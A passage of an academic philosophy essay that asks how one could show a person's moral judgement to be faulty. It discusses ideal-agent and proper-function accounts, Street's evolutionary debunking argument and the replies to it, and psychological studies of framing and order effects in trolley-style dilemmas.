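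Smith has since tried to exclude such people by a route closer to Korsgaard's. He starts from the idea that, for some kinds of thing, what they are determines what makes them good of their kind. A parasite lives off its host, so the best parasites do this most successfully. An agent forms desires and beliefs about how to satisfy them, and the best agents most reliably do what they have reason to do, whatever their circumstances. That reliability is at risk if an agent's later self or his neighbours may want to thwart him. Smith concludes that all ideal agents would want everyone to have the abilities they need to pursue their aims, which he calls helping, and would also want not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities. Caligula lacks both desires, so he is not an ideal agent.

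But Caligula's plans are safer when other people are unwilling to interfere with him, whereas his own unwillingness to interfere protects them. He could agree that he would do best among considerate people and still see no defect in being the exception. Smith answers by making it part of the ideal that an ideal agent lives among other ideal agents, and by applying one standard to them all, but Caligula will ask what entitles Smith to do that. David Enoch's objection to Korsgaard also seems to apply. Someone who learns that he falls short as an agent can ask why he should care about being a good one, since the fact that something is good of its kind doesn't by itself give us a reason to be like it.

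Smith concedes that even if the argument works, it leaves the content and weights of these reasons "extremely vague". He thinks people will have to settle them by further philosophy or by agreeing on social rules. The magistrate wanted to know which is weightier, the reason to help the five hostages or the reason not to interfere with the one man.

### Parfit's claim and distorting influences

Parfit also expected people to agree, though he didn't think their agreement would make anything true. He believed there are truths about what matters, which we can recognise by intuition, and he saw that deep disagreement among ideally placed judges would cast doubt on that ability. In *On What Matters* he therefore predicted that we would have similar normative beliefs, meaning beliefs about reasons and about what people ought to do, if we knew all the relevant non-normative facts, used the same normative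 concepts, understood and carefully reflected on the arguments, and were free from any distorting influence.

He claimed only that our beliefs would be similar. He would be right if everyone came to agree about torture and promises while a few hard cases stayed open, and Ruth and Saul's could be one of those cases.

The condition about concepts excludes more people than one might expect. Bernard Williams denied that anyone has reasons independent of their own motives, and Parfit came to suspect that Williams lacked the concept of a reason that Parfit was using. If so, they never disagreed, and Williams's denial is not evidence against the prediction. A critic who rejects the view after reading everything can always turn out not to have understood the words, as with Anscombe's opponents and the word "unjust".

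The condition about distortion matters most, because if someone meets the other three and still dissents, we will naturally suspect that they fail this one. Sometimes we can identify a distortion without knowing the right answer. Suppose a man thought inheritance tax was fair until he learned that his uncle had left him money, and now thinks it unjust, though he has heard no new arguments. We can conclude that money is affecting his judgement without having any view about the tax. We do assume that his own gain has no bearing on whether the tax is just, but he would probably grant that. Exhaustion is even easier to identify as a distortion, since it also causes mistakes in arithmetic, where we can check the answers.

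Other influences are harder to classify. Suppose a mother believes, because she loves her child, that she should rescue the child before two strangers. A strict utilitarian says that love has distorted her judgement, while she says that it lets her see what parents owe their children. They agree about what caused her belief, but they can't settle whether it distorts her judgement without deciding whether parents have such duties. Similarly, Saul says that Ruth's horror at the scaffold distorts her judgement, and she says that his detachment distorts his. Parfit treated religion as an obstacle to moral reasoning, but a believer who thinks that God revealed the moral law will think that losing one's faith is the distortion. Street has even argued that if there are moral truths independent of us, natural selection distorts everyone's values.

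So Parfit's claim is a real prediction only if someone lists the distortions before finding out who disagrees. That list will face the same dilemma as Firth's description of the ideal observer, because it can exclude Ruth or Saul only by counting her horror or his detachment as a distortion.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

An example in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) seems to show a plain failure of evaluation without relying on any moral premise. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he never cares about those on a Tuesday. Offered a slightly painful operation on Wednesday or an agonising one on Tuesday, he chooses Tuesday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that the pain will be just as bad and just as much his own. Nobody else is involved, so if there is something wrong with his choice, we can apparently see this without relying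 on ethics.

Street defended the man by asking what happens on Tuesday. On one reading, his preferences change at midnight, and he wakes up appalled at what he has arranged. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) repeats her observation that his earlier selves are then effectively at war with his Tuesday self, plotting to make it suffer. Strict coherence at any one time doesn't forbid this strange predicament, and Smith's recent argument partly tries to explain what is wrong with treating one's future self as an enemy. On the other reading, the man doesn't mind the sensation on Tuesdays at all, so it is doubtful that he is suffering, and his choice looks sensible for someone with such unusual reactions.

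A man might also suffer on Tuesday, hate every minute of it, and still insist that day that he was right to disregard it. He is as consistent as Caligula, yet most people will feel sure that he has made a mistake. Smith would say that his desires are not "suitably general", since a concern to avoid pain except on Tuesdays contains an unjustified exception. This criticism sounds purely formal and requires no moral view, but it does require the evaluative view that the day of the week makes no difference to how much a pain matters. The man rejects that premise, though almost everyone else accepts it.

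A requirement of generality doesn't rule out Caligula's aims, since he can want everyone to suffer on every day of the week. It doesn't settle the dispute between Ruth and Saul either. Saul can say that a death is equally bad whether the magistrate or the mob causes it, and that minding the first kind so much more is as arbitrary as ignoring suffering on Tuesdays. Ruth will answer that killing a man differs from failing to rescue one in a way that Tuesday doesn't differ from Wednesday. They agree that an exception for Tuesdays is arbitrary but disagree about whether hers is. To resolve this, they would have to know whether it matters who does the killing.

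## Defining sound moral judgement by natural or designed function

Ruth might take her standard from medicine instead of logic. A doctor can tell that a man's heart is failing without deciding whether his aims are sensible, because she knows what hearts do and finds that his isn't doing it. If the capacities that produce moral judgements also have a function, Ruth could find out what it is and then check whether Saul's are performing it. "Works properly" would then mean the same in her argument as in medicine.

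### Selected effects and design plans

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan explained the difference by the heart's evolutionary history. Hearts that pumped helped our ancestors survive and have children, which is why we have hearts, whereas the noise contributed nothing. On this view, a trait's function is its selected effect, meaning whatever natural selection favoured it for doing. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, so we can call it defective. A trait can also have a function that it usually fails to perform. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, though most sperm never reach one.

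Alvin Plantinga, who bases a theory of knowledge on proper function, speaks of a design plan instead. According to Boyce and Plantinga's *Proper Functionalism*, a design plan specifies how a thing is supposed to respond in each circumstance and what purpose the response serves. A human heart, for example, is supposed to beat about 70 times a minute. This doesn't obviously require a designer, since biologists who don't believe in one still talk about how hearts are supposed to work. Plantinga thinks only a designer could explain such talk. Millikan and others explain it by evolution, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism*.

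Plantinga uses design plans to define warrant, his word for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. Boyce and Plantinga describe an old forest ranger who believes that the wind is blowing because he seems to hear his wind chimes. He has gone too deaf to hear them and is hallucinating the sound, but the wind happens to be blowing. His belief is true and seems well founded to him, but it isn't knowledge, because his hearing isn't working properly.

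Roughly, Plantinga holds that a belief has warrant if it meets four conditions:

1. The faculties that produced it are working properly.
2. They are working in the kind of environment that their design plan allows for.
3. The plan aims at true beliefs, rather than at something else such as survival or comfort.
4. The plan is a good one, so that beliefs formed according to it in that environment are very likely to be true.

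The third condition matters because some mental habits may serve ends other than true belief. A patient who overestimates his chances of recovery may live longer because of it, so his optimism could be working as it should. The fourth condition rules out cases of bad design. Boyce and Plantinga imagine a well-meaning but incompetent angel who creates a race of thinkers with mostly absurd beliefs. If one of them happens to believe something true, he is following the angel's plan, but his belief still isn't knowledge.

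On both accounts, a thing's function can depend on its origin as well as its present state. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of Ruth. Ernest Sosa used a story of this kind, adapted from Donald Davidson, against Plantinga. The copy gives the same verdicts for the same apparent reasons, but she has no ancestors and no designer, so her moral capacities seem to have no function and cannot work properly. Boyce and Plantinga doubt that such a creature is possible, and reply that if she is, her true beliefs are true only by accident. That may be acceptable in a theory of knowledge, but if Ruth judges the magistrate's case well, he would do equally well to consult her copy. He seems to care about function only as a sign that someone's verdicts are likely to be right.

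### Butler on the authority of conscience

Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman, defended an early version of this approach in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). He compared human nature to a watch. Someone who has seen all the parts of a watch doesn't understand it until he knows how they fit together to tell the time. Similarly, Butler thought, we can list a person's appetites, passions and self-love, but we don't understand human nature until we see that conscience has authority over the rest. He distinguished authority from power. A man's anger may be stronger than his conscience, as a mob may be stronger than a magistrate, but Butler thought he still acts against his nature if he gives in to the anger.

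Butler believed that almost any fair-minded person who asked himself whether an action was right would answer correctly, unless superstition or partiality to himself misled him. Ruth and Saul are neither superstitious nor partial to themselves. Both already obey conscience rather than anger or self-interest, so Butler's advice to do so would not help them. They need to know whose conscience is working properly. Just as a watch with all its parts correctly connected can still be an hour slow, a person whose conscience governs his other motives can still judge wrongly.

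Butler came closer to their dispute in a short essay on virtue from 1736. He observed that we condemn injustice and unprovoked violence without first working out how they affect total happiness, and he concluded that benevolence is not the whole of virtue. But he also considered that God might care only about happiness. In that case, God would have given us this conscience because he foresaw that people who hate injustice for its own sake would be happier overall than people who are merely benevolent. Butler thought we should follow our conscience in either case.

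Saul could accept the whole story and still say that Ruth is wrong about the magistrate. He could say that her horror is just what her designer intended, but that God gave it to her to make people happier, not to make her right in every case. In Plantinga's terms, her conscience would be working properly on a design plan that does not aim at truth. So Ruth has to say what moral judgement is for before she can use function as a test.

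### If moral judgement serves cooperation or reproduction

A biologist might conclude that our capacities for moral judgement spread because they helped people to cooperate, or because people who had them left more children. She could reach either conclusion without holding a moral opinion, so a specification based on her findings would be neutral. Suppose she finds that groups prospered when their members refused to sacrifice an innocent companion, because they could then trust one another. Ruth's reaction would count as proper functioning and Saul's as a malfunction. But Saul can accept everything the biologist tells him and still think that five deaths are worse than one, because he never claimed that framing innocent people would have helped anyone's ancestors. Ruth would respond in much the same way if the biologist had found the reverse.

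Some philosophers would connect function with truth by identifying moral facts with natural ones. If wrongness is just the tendency to undermine cooperation, then people who detect threats to cooperation detect wrongness. But neither Ruth nor Saul believes that this is all there is to wrongness, and the biologist cannot show that it is by studying how their ancestors lived. Philosophers still dispute such views. Timothy Williamson replied in 2025 to criticism of one naturalist version of realism, and Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, answers that even knowing many facts about what we ought to do does not settle what to do.

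Moral capacities can fulfil their biological function and still produce bad judgement, as favouritism towards one's own group shows. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, suggests that people tend to treat outsiders worse because ancestors who did so gave most of their help to relatives and to people likely to return it. If she is right, the mob's ringleader, who thinks the scapegoat's people count for less, may have moral capacities that work just as they evolved to. Ruth and Saul, who count strangers' lives equally, might then have a disorder by the biological standard.

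People who think favouritism is wrong will reject this diagnosis. They might answer that the true function of moral judgement is fairness and that favouritism is a side effect, and a biologist might find evidence for this. But if they say so only because they disapprove of favouritism, they are choosing the function to suit their moral view, whereas biologists identified the heart's function without relying on one.

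People can also recognise a bias without knowing where it came from. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova cites research in which people judging job applications preferred candidates with stereotypically white names to those with identical CVs but stereotypically black names. She points out that such people should doubt their judgement whether or not the preference evolved, because they already believe that a name has no bearing on how well someone will do the job.

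### If it serves truth or a designer's purpose

The function of moral judgement might instead be to discover moral truths. If Ruth's capacities performed this function well, we would have good reason to trust her verdicts. But to find out whether they do, we would have to compare her verdicts with the moral truth. The optician could check answers against the printer's record, but we can learn the moral truth only by making moral judgements.

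It can also be hard to recognise an interference with such a function. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Plantinga lists influences that can skew the proper function of our faculties, including envy, hate, greed and mother love. A mother who can't believe her son is a thief may well be deceived by love, and the stolen goods under his bed would show it. But if she thinks she should rescue him before two strangers, we can't call her love an interference without a view about what parents owe their children, which is the same difficulty we had with Parfit's distorting influences.

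A believer may say that God designed moral judgement to tell right from wrong. If so, we should trust people whose judgement works as God intended. But this assumes that God wanted us to have true moral beliefs, and Butler's suggestion about happiness shows that even a benevolent designer might have cared more about something else. It also assumes that our designer is good. Given the power, Caligula might design people who feel that they ought to torture each other, and their consciences would be working properly when they felt this.

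To rule this out, we have to assume that our own designer is better than Caligula, and we would be making that judgement with the faculty we were trying to test. Defining goodness as whatever the designer wants would not help, because Caligula's creatures could adopt the same definition. People who share a faith can rely on God's goodness when they argue with one another. But even if Ruth and Saul both believed in a good God, they could disagree about whether such a God would want a conscience that protects the innocent man or one that saves the five.

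### Street's Darwinian dilemma

A moral faculty shaped by selection for reproduction might still be reliable, as eyes are. Street argues that realists, who believe in moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, have no good way to explain how it could be. She applies her argument to all values, not only moral ones:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people judge to be valuable.
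2. Realists must say either that this influence had some relation to the independent truths about value or that it had none.
3. If it had none, most of our judgements about value are probably mistaken, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. If it had some relation, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
5. So realists cannot give an acceptable account of how evolution has affected our values.

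For the first premise, Street points to judgements that nearly everyone shares. People think they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should help those who have helped them. Ancestors who felt this way would have left more descendants than ancestors who felt the opposite, and chimpanzees seem to feel some of it too. On Street's account, selection worked on simple tendencies to feel that something is called for, rather than on beliefs about reasons, and these tendencies then influenced the judgements people make in words. Darwin had written that if we had evolved as hive-bees do, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers".

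Street admits that this is partly speculation, so she asks what would follow if something roughly like her evolutionary hypotheses were true. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions the hypotheses that she and others use.

Street compares realists who say that selection had no relation to the truth to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. He might arrive, but he has no reason to expect it. Realists may reply that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street answers that reflection tests some value judgements against others, so if most of our judgements were mistaken to begin with, we are checking them with judgements that have the same fault.

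Realists could instead say that judgements such as "help those who help you" spread because they were true and people who recognised such truths did better. Street calls this the tracking account. Her alternative is that the judgement spread because it linked a situation to a useful response, much as a reflex pulls your hand away from a hot stove. This hypothesis is simpler, because it does not mention independent truths about value. It is also clearer. Noticing fires and predators helps an animal avoid being killed, but it is harder to see how recognising a moral truth would help it survive. Street's hypothesis could also explain why we favour our own group. Realists who condemn this favouritism cannot explain it by saying that we recognised it was right.

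*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections fail. Street concludes instead that we should give up realism and keep our values. If evaluative truths depend on our attitudes, as she believes, it is no surprise that evolution gave us attitudes that fit them.

### Replies that start from a moral premise

Other realists have tried to explain the match between moral belief and moral truth without supposing that either caused the other. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) assumes that survival, or whatever else selection favours, is at least somewhat good. Selection gave us beliefs that encourage us to survive, such as that we have reason to eat and to protect our children. If survival is good, many of these beliefs are true. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation because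 a third thing, survival, connects the beliefs with the truths.

Erik Wielenberg uses rights as his example. According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, he thinks abilities such as reasoning evolved because they were useful, and that if anyone has rights at all, anyone with these abilities has them. People also need these abilities to believe they have rights. So if there are rights, anyone who believes she has some is correct.

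In a passage that Vavova quotes, Street objects that assuming such moral claims here is "trivially question-begging". Street compares evolution to a careless hypnotist who gives someone a belief about American presidents. Once the victim learns about the hypnosis, he cannot defend his belief by insisting that it is true and that the hypnotist must therefore have got it right. Ronald Dworkin came close to that defence when he suggested that we might count ourselves lucky that our useful beliefs and the true ones coincide.

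Whether the charge is fair depends on what Enoch is trying to do. If he wants to persuade someone who doubts every moral claim, he begs the question, because that person has no reason to grant that survival is good. Evolution would presumably have led us to think survival good whether or not it was. But Street also argued that realists, if they accept the science, must see the truth of their own moral beliefs as a fluke. Enoch may answer this with beliefs that realists already hold, just as anyone accused of inconsistency may cite her own beliefs to show that they are consistent.

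A reply of this second kind does little to show that the beliefs are true. The ringleader could argue that the success of one's own group is good, that selection favoured people who promoted it, and that his beliefs about loyalty therefore tend to be true. He would be reconciling his moral beliefs with evolution much as Enoch does. We could object that his moral premise is false, but that objection would rely on our own moral judgement.

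The replies do not help with the magistrate either. Ruth and Saul share Enoch's premise that survival is good, but it does not settle whether the magistrate may kill one man so that five survive. They may not share Wielenberg's premise. Saul might deny that people have rights, or think that five lives can outweigh any right the scapegoat has.

### What is left to judge by

Vavova agrees with Street that a proper reply cannot assume the beliefs in question. But she denies that we must give up our moral beliefs just because we have no such reply. That would require the principle that we can rationally keep a belief only if we have good reason to think it true, and that this reason must not depend on any of the beliefs in question. She rejects this principle and shows what happens when it is applied to perception. If we set aside everything we have learned through our senses, we lose biology,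 including the theory of evolution, and have nothing left with which to show that our senses are reliable. We can test our eyes against our ears, but only if we trust our ears. The principle would therefore require us to give up almost everything we believe, whether or not evolution had influenced our beliefs.

Vavova therefore proposes a weaker principle, that you must give up a belief if you have good reason to think it mistaken. The debunker now has to show that evolution has probably led us into moral error, which requires the premise that useful moral beliefs differ from true ones. Vavova accepts that premise, but partly because of her own moral beliefs. For example, she thinks racial discrimination is wrong, although suspicion of people who look different may once have been useful.

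In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova argues that either we have no reason to worry about our moral beliefs, or we have some reason but can correct ourselves. If an evolutionary debunker asks us to set aside every moral belief, we must also set aside the belief that discrimination is wrong. For all we would then know, morality might require us to throw ourselves off cliffs, or to do exactly what helped our ancestors to breed. We therefore couldn't say that evolution had led us astray. If the debunker lets us keep some moral beliefs, we can recognise discrimination as a mistake. But we can also keep the beliefs that pain is bad and survival is good, and conclude that evolution led us roughly right about those.

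Without any moral premises, we cannot call our moral faculty reliable or unreliable. A debunker might reply that she does not need to show that our moral beliefs are false. If you find out that someone painted the reading on a thermometer, you should stop relying on it even if you have no idea how warm the room is. This is a good reply, and it should worry people who trust their moral faculty merely because they have it. But you can know that the thermometer is unreliable, rather than just untested, only if you know something about temperature, such as that it changes while the paint does not. Basic moral truths, if there are any, presumably do not change from day to day, so we cannot fault our moral faculty for the same reason.

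Perception does have an advantage over moral judgement. Once we trust our senses, we can use them to work out how eyes function and why good eyesight was useful to our ancestors, and that explanation includes the fires and predators they saw. We can also discover where our eyes fail, as when a stick in water looks bent but feels straight. But an explanation of how moral judgement evolved need not include any moral truth. For Ruth's purposes, however, it matters more that Saul trusts eyesight too. He does not object when the optician uses her own eyes to read the printer's record, but he will object if Ruth uses her conscience to show that her conscience works.

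Saul might prefer a narrower argument that discredits Ruth's verdict but not his own. Vavova discusses one from Peter Singer and Joshua Greene. Most people would divert a runaway tram like Foot's towards the one man, but think it wrong to push somebody in front of it to save the five. Singer and Greene suggest that we recoil from pushing because our ancestors could kill each other at close quarters, whereas levers and switches are too recent to have had the same effect. They think this difference is morally irrelevant, so they conclude that we should distrust our horror at pushing and trust the judgement that saves more lives. Saul could try to explain Ruth's horror at the framing in a similar way.

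Vavova replies that the biology adds nothing. If it makes no moral difference how one kills, we already have reason to distrust the horror, and if it does make a difference, the horror may be a response to it. Saul also needs an explanation that applies only to Ruth, but evolution probably influenced his concern for the five as well. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, makes this point about utilitarians. If selection produced our concern for people close to us, and utilitarians extended it to everyone by reasoning, then an argument that discredits the original concern also casts doubt on the extension. To show that Ruth in particular is at fault, Saul would have to find a defect in her that he does not share to the same degree, such as a brain injury that affected how she judges.

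## What experiments can show about faulty moral judgement

Some methods psychologists have used to look for defects in moral judgement seem to need no list of correct moral answers. If people contradict themselves, or if someone with a brain injury reaches an odd verdict, we may be able to tell that something has gone wrong before we know which verdict is right.

### Verdicts that change with the wording

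Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people dilemmas in which somebody would die whatever they chose. Half the participants read descriptions worded in terms of killing, and the other half read descriptions worded in terms of saving, although the outcomes were identical. In the tram case, people were more willing to throw the switch when told that it would save the five than when told that it would kill the one. In a further study, the researchers varied the order of the dilemmas. Psychologists call a change in judgement caused by presentation a framing effect.

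Suppose Saul approves when he reads that the magistrate will save five people, but would have disapproved if he had read that the magistrate will have one man killed. Both descriptions fit the same act, so one verdict must be mistaken, and we can know this without knowing which. Most experimenters show each person only one version, so Saul may never give both verdicts. As Demaree-Cotton (2014) explains in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, the conflict is between the verdict someone gives and the one they would have given under the other wording.

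The argument needs the moral premise that neither the wording of a case nor its place in a series affects whether an act is right. Few moral premises are less controversial. Ruth and Saul both accept it, and presumably the mob's ringleader does too. A specification that requires the same verdict however a case is worded is therefore a shared-premise specification.

Much of the later research uses a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless officials adopt one of two programmes. One will certainly save 200, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72% of participants preferred the certain programme when told that it would save 200 people, but only 22% did when told that 400 people would die, which is the same outcome.

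McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments of this general kind, with 49,564 participants. In experiments that gave each group a different wording, the groups' answers differed by half a standard deviation on average. If you picked one person from each group at random, their answers would differ in the expected direction about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if wording had no effect. But small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, probably because they were never published. Correcting for this reduced the difference to 0.22 standard deviations, which lowers the 64% to about 56%. Most of the results also came from the disease problem or variations on it, so they are better evidence about gambling with lives than about executing an innocent man.

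### Whether training makes verdicts steadier

If these errors came from inexperience, philosophers should make fewer of them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. Participants judged several cases in varying order, including whether to divert a runaway boxcar onto one person and whether to push a man into its path. They tended to condemn the pushing in either order, but they tended to accept the diversion if they judged it first and condemn it if they judged the pushing first. Order shifted philosophers' verdicts as much as everyone else's, even among those with doctorates who specialised in ethics or claimed competence in it.

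The researchers then asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good result than as a side effect of achieving it. Ruth might well appeal to this doctrine, since the magistrate would be using the scapegoat's death as a means of calming the mob. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement of the Famous Doctrine* (2012), a blog post by Schwitzgebel, reports that 62% of the philosophers who had judged the diversion first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had judged the pushing first. When the researchers arranged two sets of cases to shift opinion in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel suggested that philosophers used their skill partly to find principles to defend verdicts that the order of the cases had already influenced.

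In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, repeated the test with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. They made half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and asked them to consider other versions of each case. The order of the cases still affected the answers. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two boxcar cases as equally bad or good when the diversion came first, and 56% did when it came second. The wording effect did not shrink either. In disaster problems like Tversky and Kahneman's, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when they were worded in terms of people saved. These effects were no smaller among participants who were made to reflect, who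 were familiar with the problems, or who said they already had stable opinions about them.

But this time the order of the cases had no detectable effect on whether philosophers accepted the doctrine. The figures were 59% and 62%, a small difference in the opposite direction from before. This matters because the doctrine question came at the end, when everyone had seen the same cases, whereas the individual ratings came one at a time, and a person might have wished to revise the first after seeing the second. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* cites evidence that order effects arise because people treat the case they have just judged as new evidence and revise their beliefs. Doing so could be reasonable, but this explanation is less likely for the philosophers, since 77% of them already knew about such cases and the doctrine.

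The wording effect may also have an innocent explanation. David Mandel suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", in which case the certain programme is better under the first description. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on these problems know the numbers are meant to be exact, so they should have shown a smaller effect, but they did not. Kauppinen defends ethicists differently in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*. He thinks their expertise lies in considering a case in its theoretical context, alongside related cases, and not in giving quick answers to a questionnaire. If he is right, these experiments did not test that expertise, so they also provide no evidence that ethicists have it.

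### How many verdicts change

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 2008 that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to accept without independent support. Demaree-Cotton replied that he had not worked out how often presentation changes a verdict. She collected studies that asked for explicitly moral judgements, leaving out Petrinovich and O'Neill's because it asked people to choose an action. In one study, by Haidt and Baron, participants read about a man who lies about a defect when selling his car, in one version to a stranger and in the other to a friend. Of those who read about the stranger first, 88% judged it worse to lie to the friend, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton inferred that 22% would have judged differently in the other order. Averaging across the studies that found an effect, she estimated that about 80%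 of verdicts would have stayed the same, and she tentatively thought this was enough to give moral intuitions some initial trust.

McDonald, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues object that a difference between two groups does not give the chance that a particular person would change their mind. In Haidt and Baron's study, 22% would have changed if everyone whose verdict depended on the order moved in the same direction. But changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out, so the same results could arise if 34% moved one way and 12% the other, for a total of 46%. Demaree-Cotton's method therefore gives the smallest number of changes that would explain the results. She also admits that the studies do not show whether everyone is occasionally unsteady or a few people are unsteady all the time.

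Her estimate also doesn't measure how many verdicts are right. Suppose exactly 20% of people would change their verdict with the wording, and half of them read each version. Then half of this group, or 10% of everyone, must be wrong. The other 80% could all be right or all be wrong. Someone who approves of the execution under both wordings passes this test, and so does someone who condemns it under both. If Ruth's verdict is steady and Saul's isn't, he has some reason to distrust his, and she doesn't have that reason to distrust hers. If both are steady, as they seem to be after so much discussion, the test can't show which of them is mistaken.

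When people change their verdicts because a dilemma is presented differently, someone still has to decide which presentation misled them. In *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2021) pooled results from 46 samples, with 9,672 participants, and found that people reading a dilemma in a foreign language were more inclined to sacrifice someone for the greater good. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation overall, and a third for dilemmas that involved harming someone directly. Since the language makes no moral difference, some of these people must have been wrong. But one person could say that the foreign words dulled their sense of what they were approving, while another could say that the familiar words stirred up a prejudice against it.

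The premise is less secure when an experimenter changes more than the wording. *Framing Effect in the Trolley Problem and Footbridge Dilemma* describes an experiment in which 591 students judged tram cases that were worded positively, neutrally or negatively and put either five or fifteen people in danger. Both the wording and the number affected their answers. Saul would expect the number to matter. Someone who thinks that nobody may kill an innocent person to save any number of others would think that being swayed by the number is the same kind of mistake as being swayed by the wording. McDonald and colleagues excluded such comparisons because they alter the facts of the case. An experimenter who treated a changed fact as a mere change of wording would have to assume that the fact doesn't matter.

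Demaree-Cotton raises a similar doubt about experiments that vary who acts. In one, 90% of participants thought that "John" could permissibly kill one person to save five, but only 65% thought that "you" could. Sinnott-Armstrong treated this as a framing effect. Demaree-Cotton suspects that people know more about their own motives and abilities than about John's, and that some of this extra knowledge is morally relevant. McDonald and colleagues sensibly say that psychologists can show unreliability only where a judgement depends on factors that both sides agree are irrelevant.

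### Injured brains and callous characters

The best-known study of brain damage and moral judgement seems to favour Ruth over Saul, who might hope to show that she has an injury he lacks. In *Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested six patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This region, low in the front of the brain, is important for social emotions such as compassion and guilt. The patients still had normal intelligence. The researchers compared their answers with those of twelve healthy people and twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

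The groups agreed on many questions. Nearly everyone rejected harming someone for trivial or selfish reasons, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid caring for it. But the patients were more likely than either comparison group to approve of harm that was personal but would save several lives, in cases where ordinary people disagreed with one another. In one such case, people are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby crying, and the only way to silence the baby is to smother it.

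Kahane and Shackel replied in *Do Abnormal Responses Show Utilitarian Bias?* (2008) that these results do not show a bias towards utilitarianism. Koenigs and colleagues had sorted the cases by how personal the harm was and how far ordinary people disagreed. Neither feature guarantees that one option is utilitarian and the other is not. Researchers can tell whether patients favour utilitarian verdicts only by working out what utilitarians would say about each case, which takes moral philosophy. Koenigs and colleagues defended their conclusion in the same journal.

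Even if the damage made the patients more utilitarian, that would not show that it made them worse judges. Saul could say that the injury had removed a distortion. Brain damage can improve some decisions about money in a similar way. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) gave people repeated chances to keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that would return either nothing or $2.50. A bet returned $1.25 on average, so it was better to keep betting. Healthy people grew cautious, especially after a loss. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion kept betting and earned more.

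In another well-known experiment, patients with ventromedial damage did worse than healthy people because they kept drawing from packs of cards that paid large sums at once but lost money over time. We can tell that brain damage helped in one game and hurt in the other by counting the money, but nobody has a similar count for the crying baby. To say that the patients judged wrongly there, we would have to think either that smothering the baby is wrong or that the emotions they lacked generally guide people to the truth. Ruth may well believe both, but the scans give her no further reason to.

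In *The Mismeasure of Morals* (2011), Bartels and Pizarro looked for links between moral judgement and character. They gave students personality questionnaires and a set of dilemmas in which sacrificing someone would save more people. Students who favoured the sacrifice more often also tended to score higher for psychopathic traits, willingness to manipulate others, and a sense that life is meaningless. Bartels and Pizarro were criticising psychologists who treat utilitarian answers as correct and other answers as errors. They pointed out that, by that standard, some of the students with the least attractive characters would be the best moral judges.

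Ruth should be careful in using this against Saul. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in ten is callous, and that 60% of callous people favour the sacrifice, compared with 40% of everyone else. Learning that Saul favours it should then raise the probability that he is callous only from 10% to about 14%. Ruth knows him well enough to use better evidence, such as whether he visits his friends in hospital. Even if Saul is callous, his verdict could be right, because a person can give the right answer for bad reasons or for no particular reason.

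*'Utilitarian' Judgments in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Do Not Reflect Impartial Concern for the Greater Good* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) offers a reason to separate the verdict from the motive. In four studies, people who approved of sacrificing someone were more tolerant of clear wrongdoing in business, gave less to charity and identified less with humanity as a whole. They were no more likely than others to believe, as utilitarians usually do, that we should make large sacrifices to help distant strangers. Some people may approve of pushing a man off a bridge to save five others because killing him bothers them less, not because they care more about the five. *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* reports Kahane's broader criticism that people facing these dilemmas mostly rely on a common-sense morality concerned with justice and fairness, rather than on utilitarian or deontological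 theory.

Later researchers have tried to measure the two motives separately. Rehren (2024) explains in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* that they add dilemmas in which intervening would do more harm than it prevents. Someone who merely doesn't mind harming people will tend to approve of intervening there too, whereas someone who wants the best outcome will refuse. Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018) used this method in *Sacrificial Utilitarian Judgments Do Reflect Concern for the Greater Good* and found that antisocial traits went with a weaker aversion to causing harm rather than a stronger concern for outcomes. Saul can fairly claim to have that concern, provided he would condemn the magistrate for killing five people to save one.

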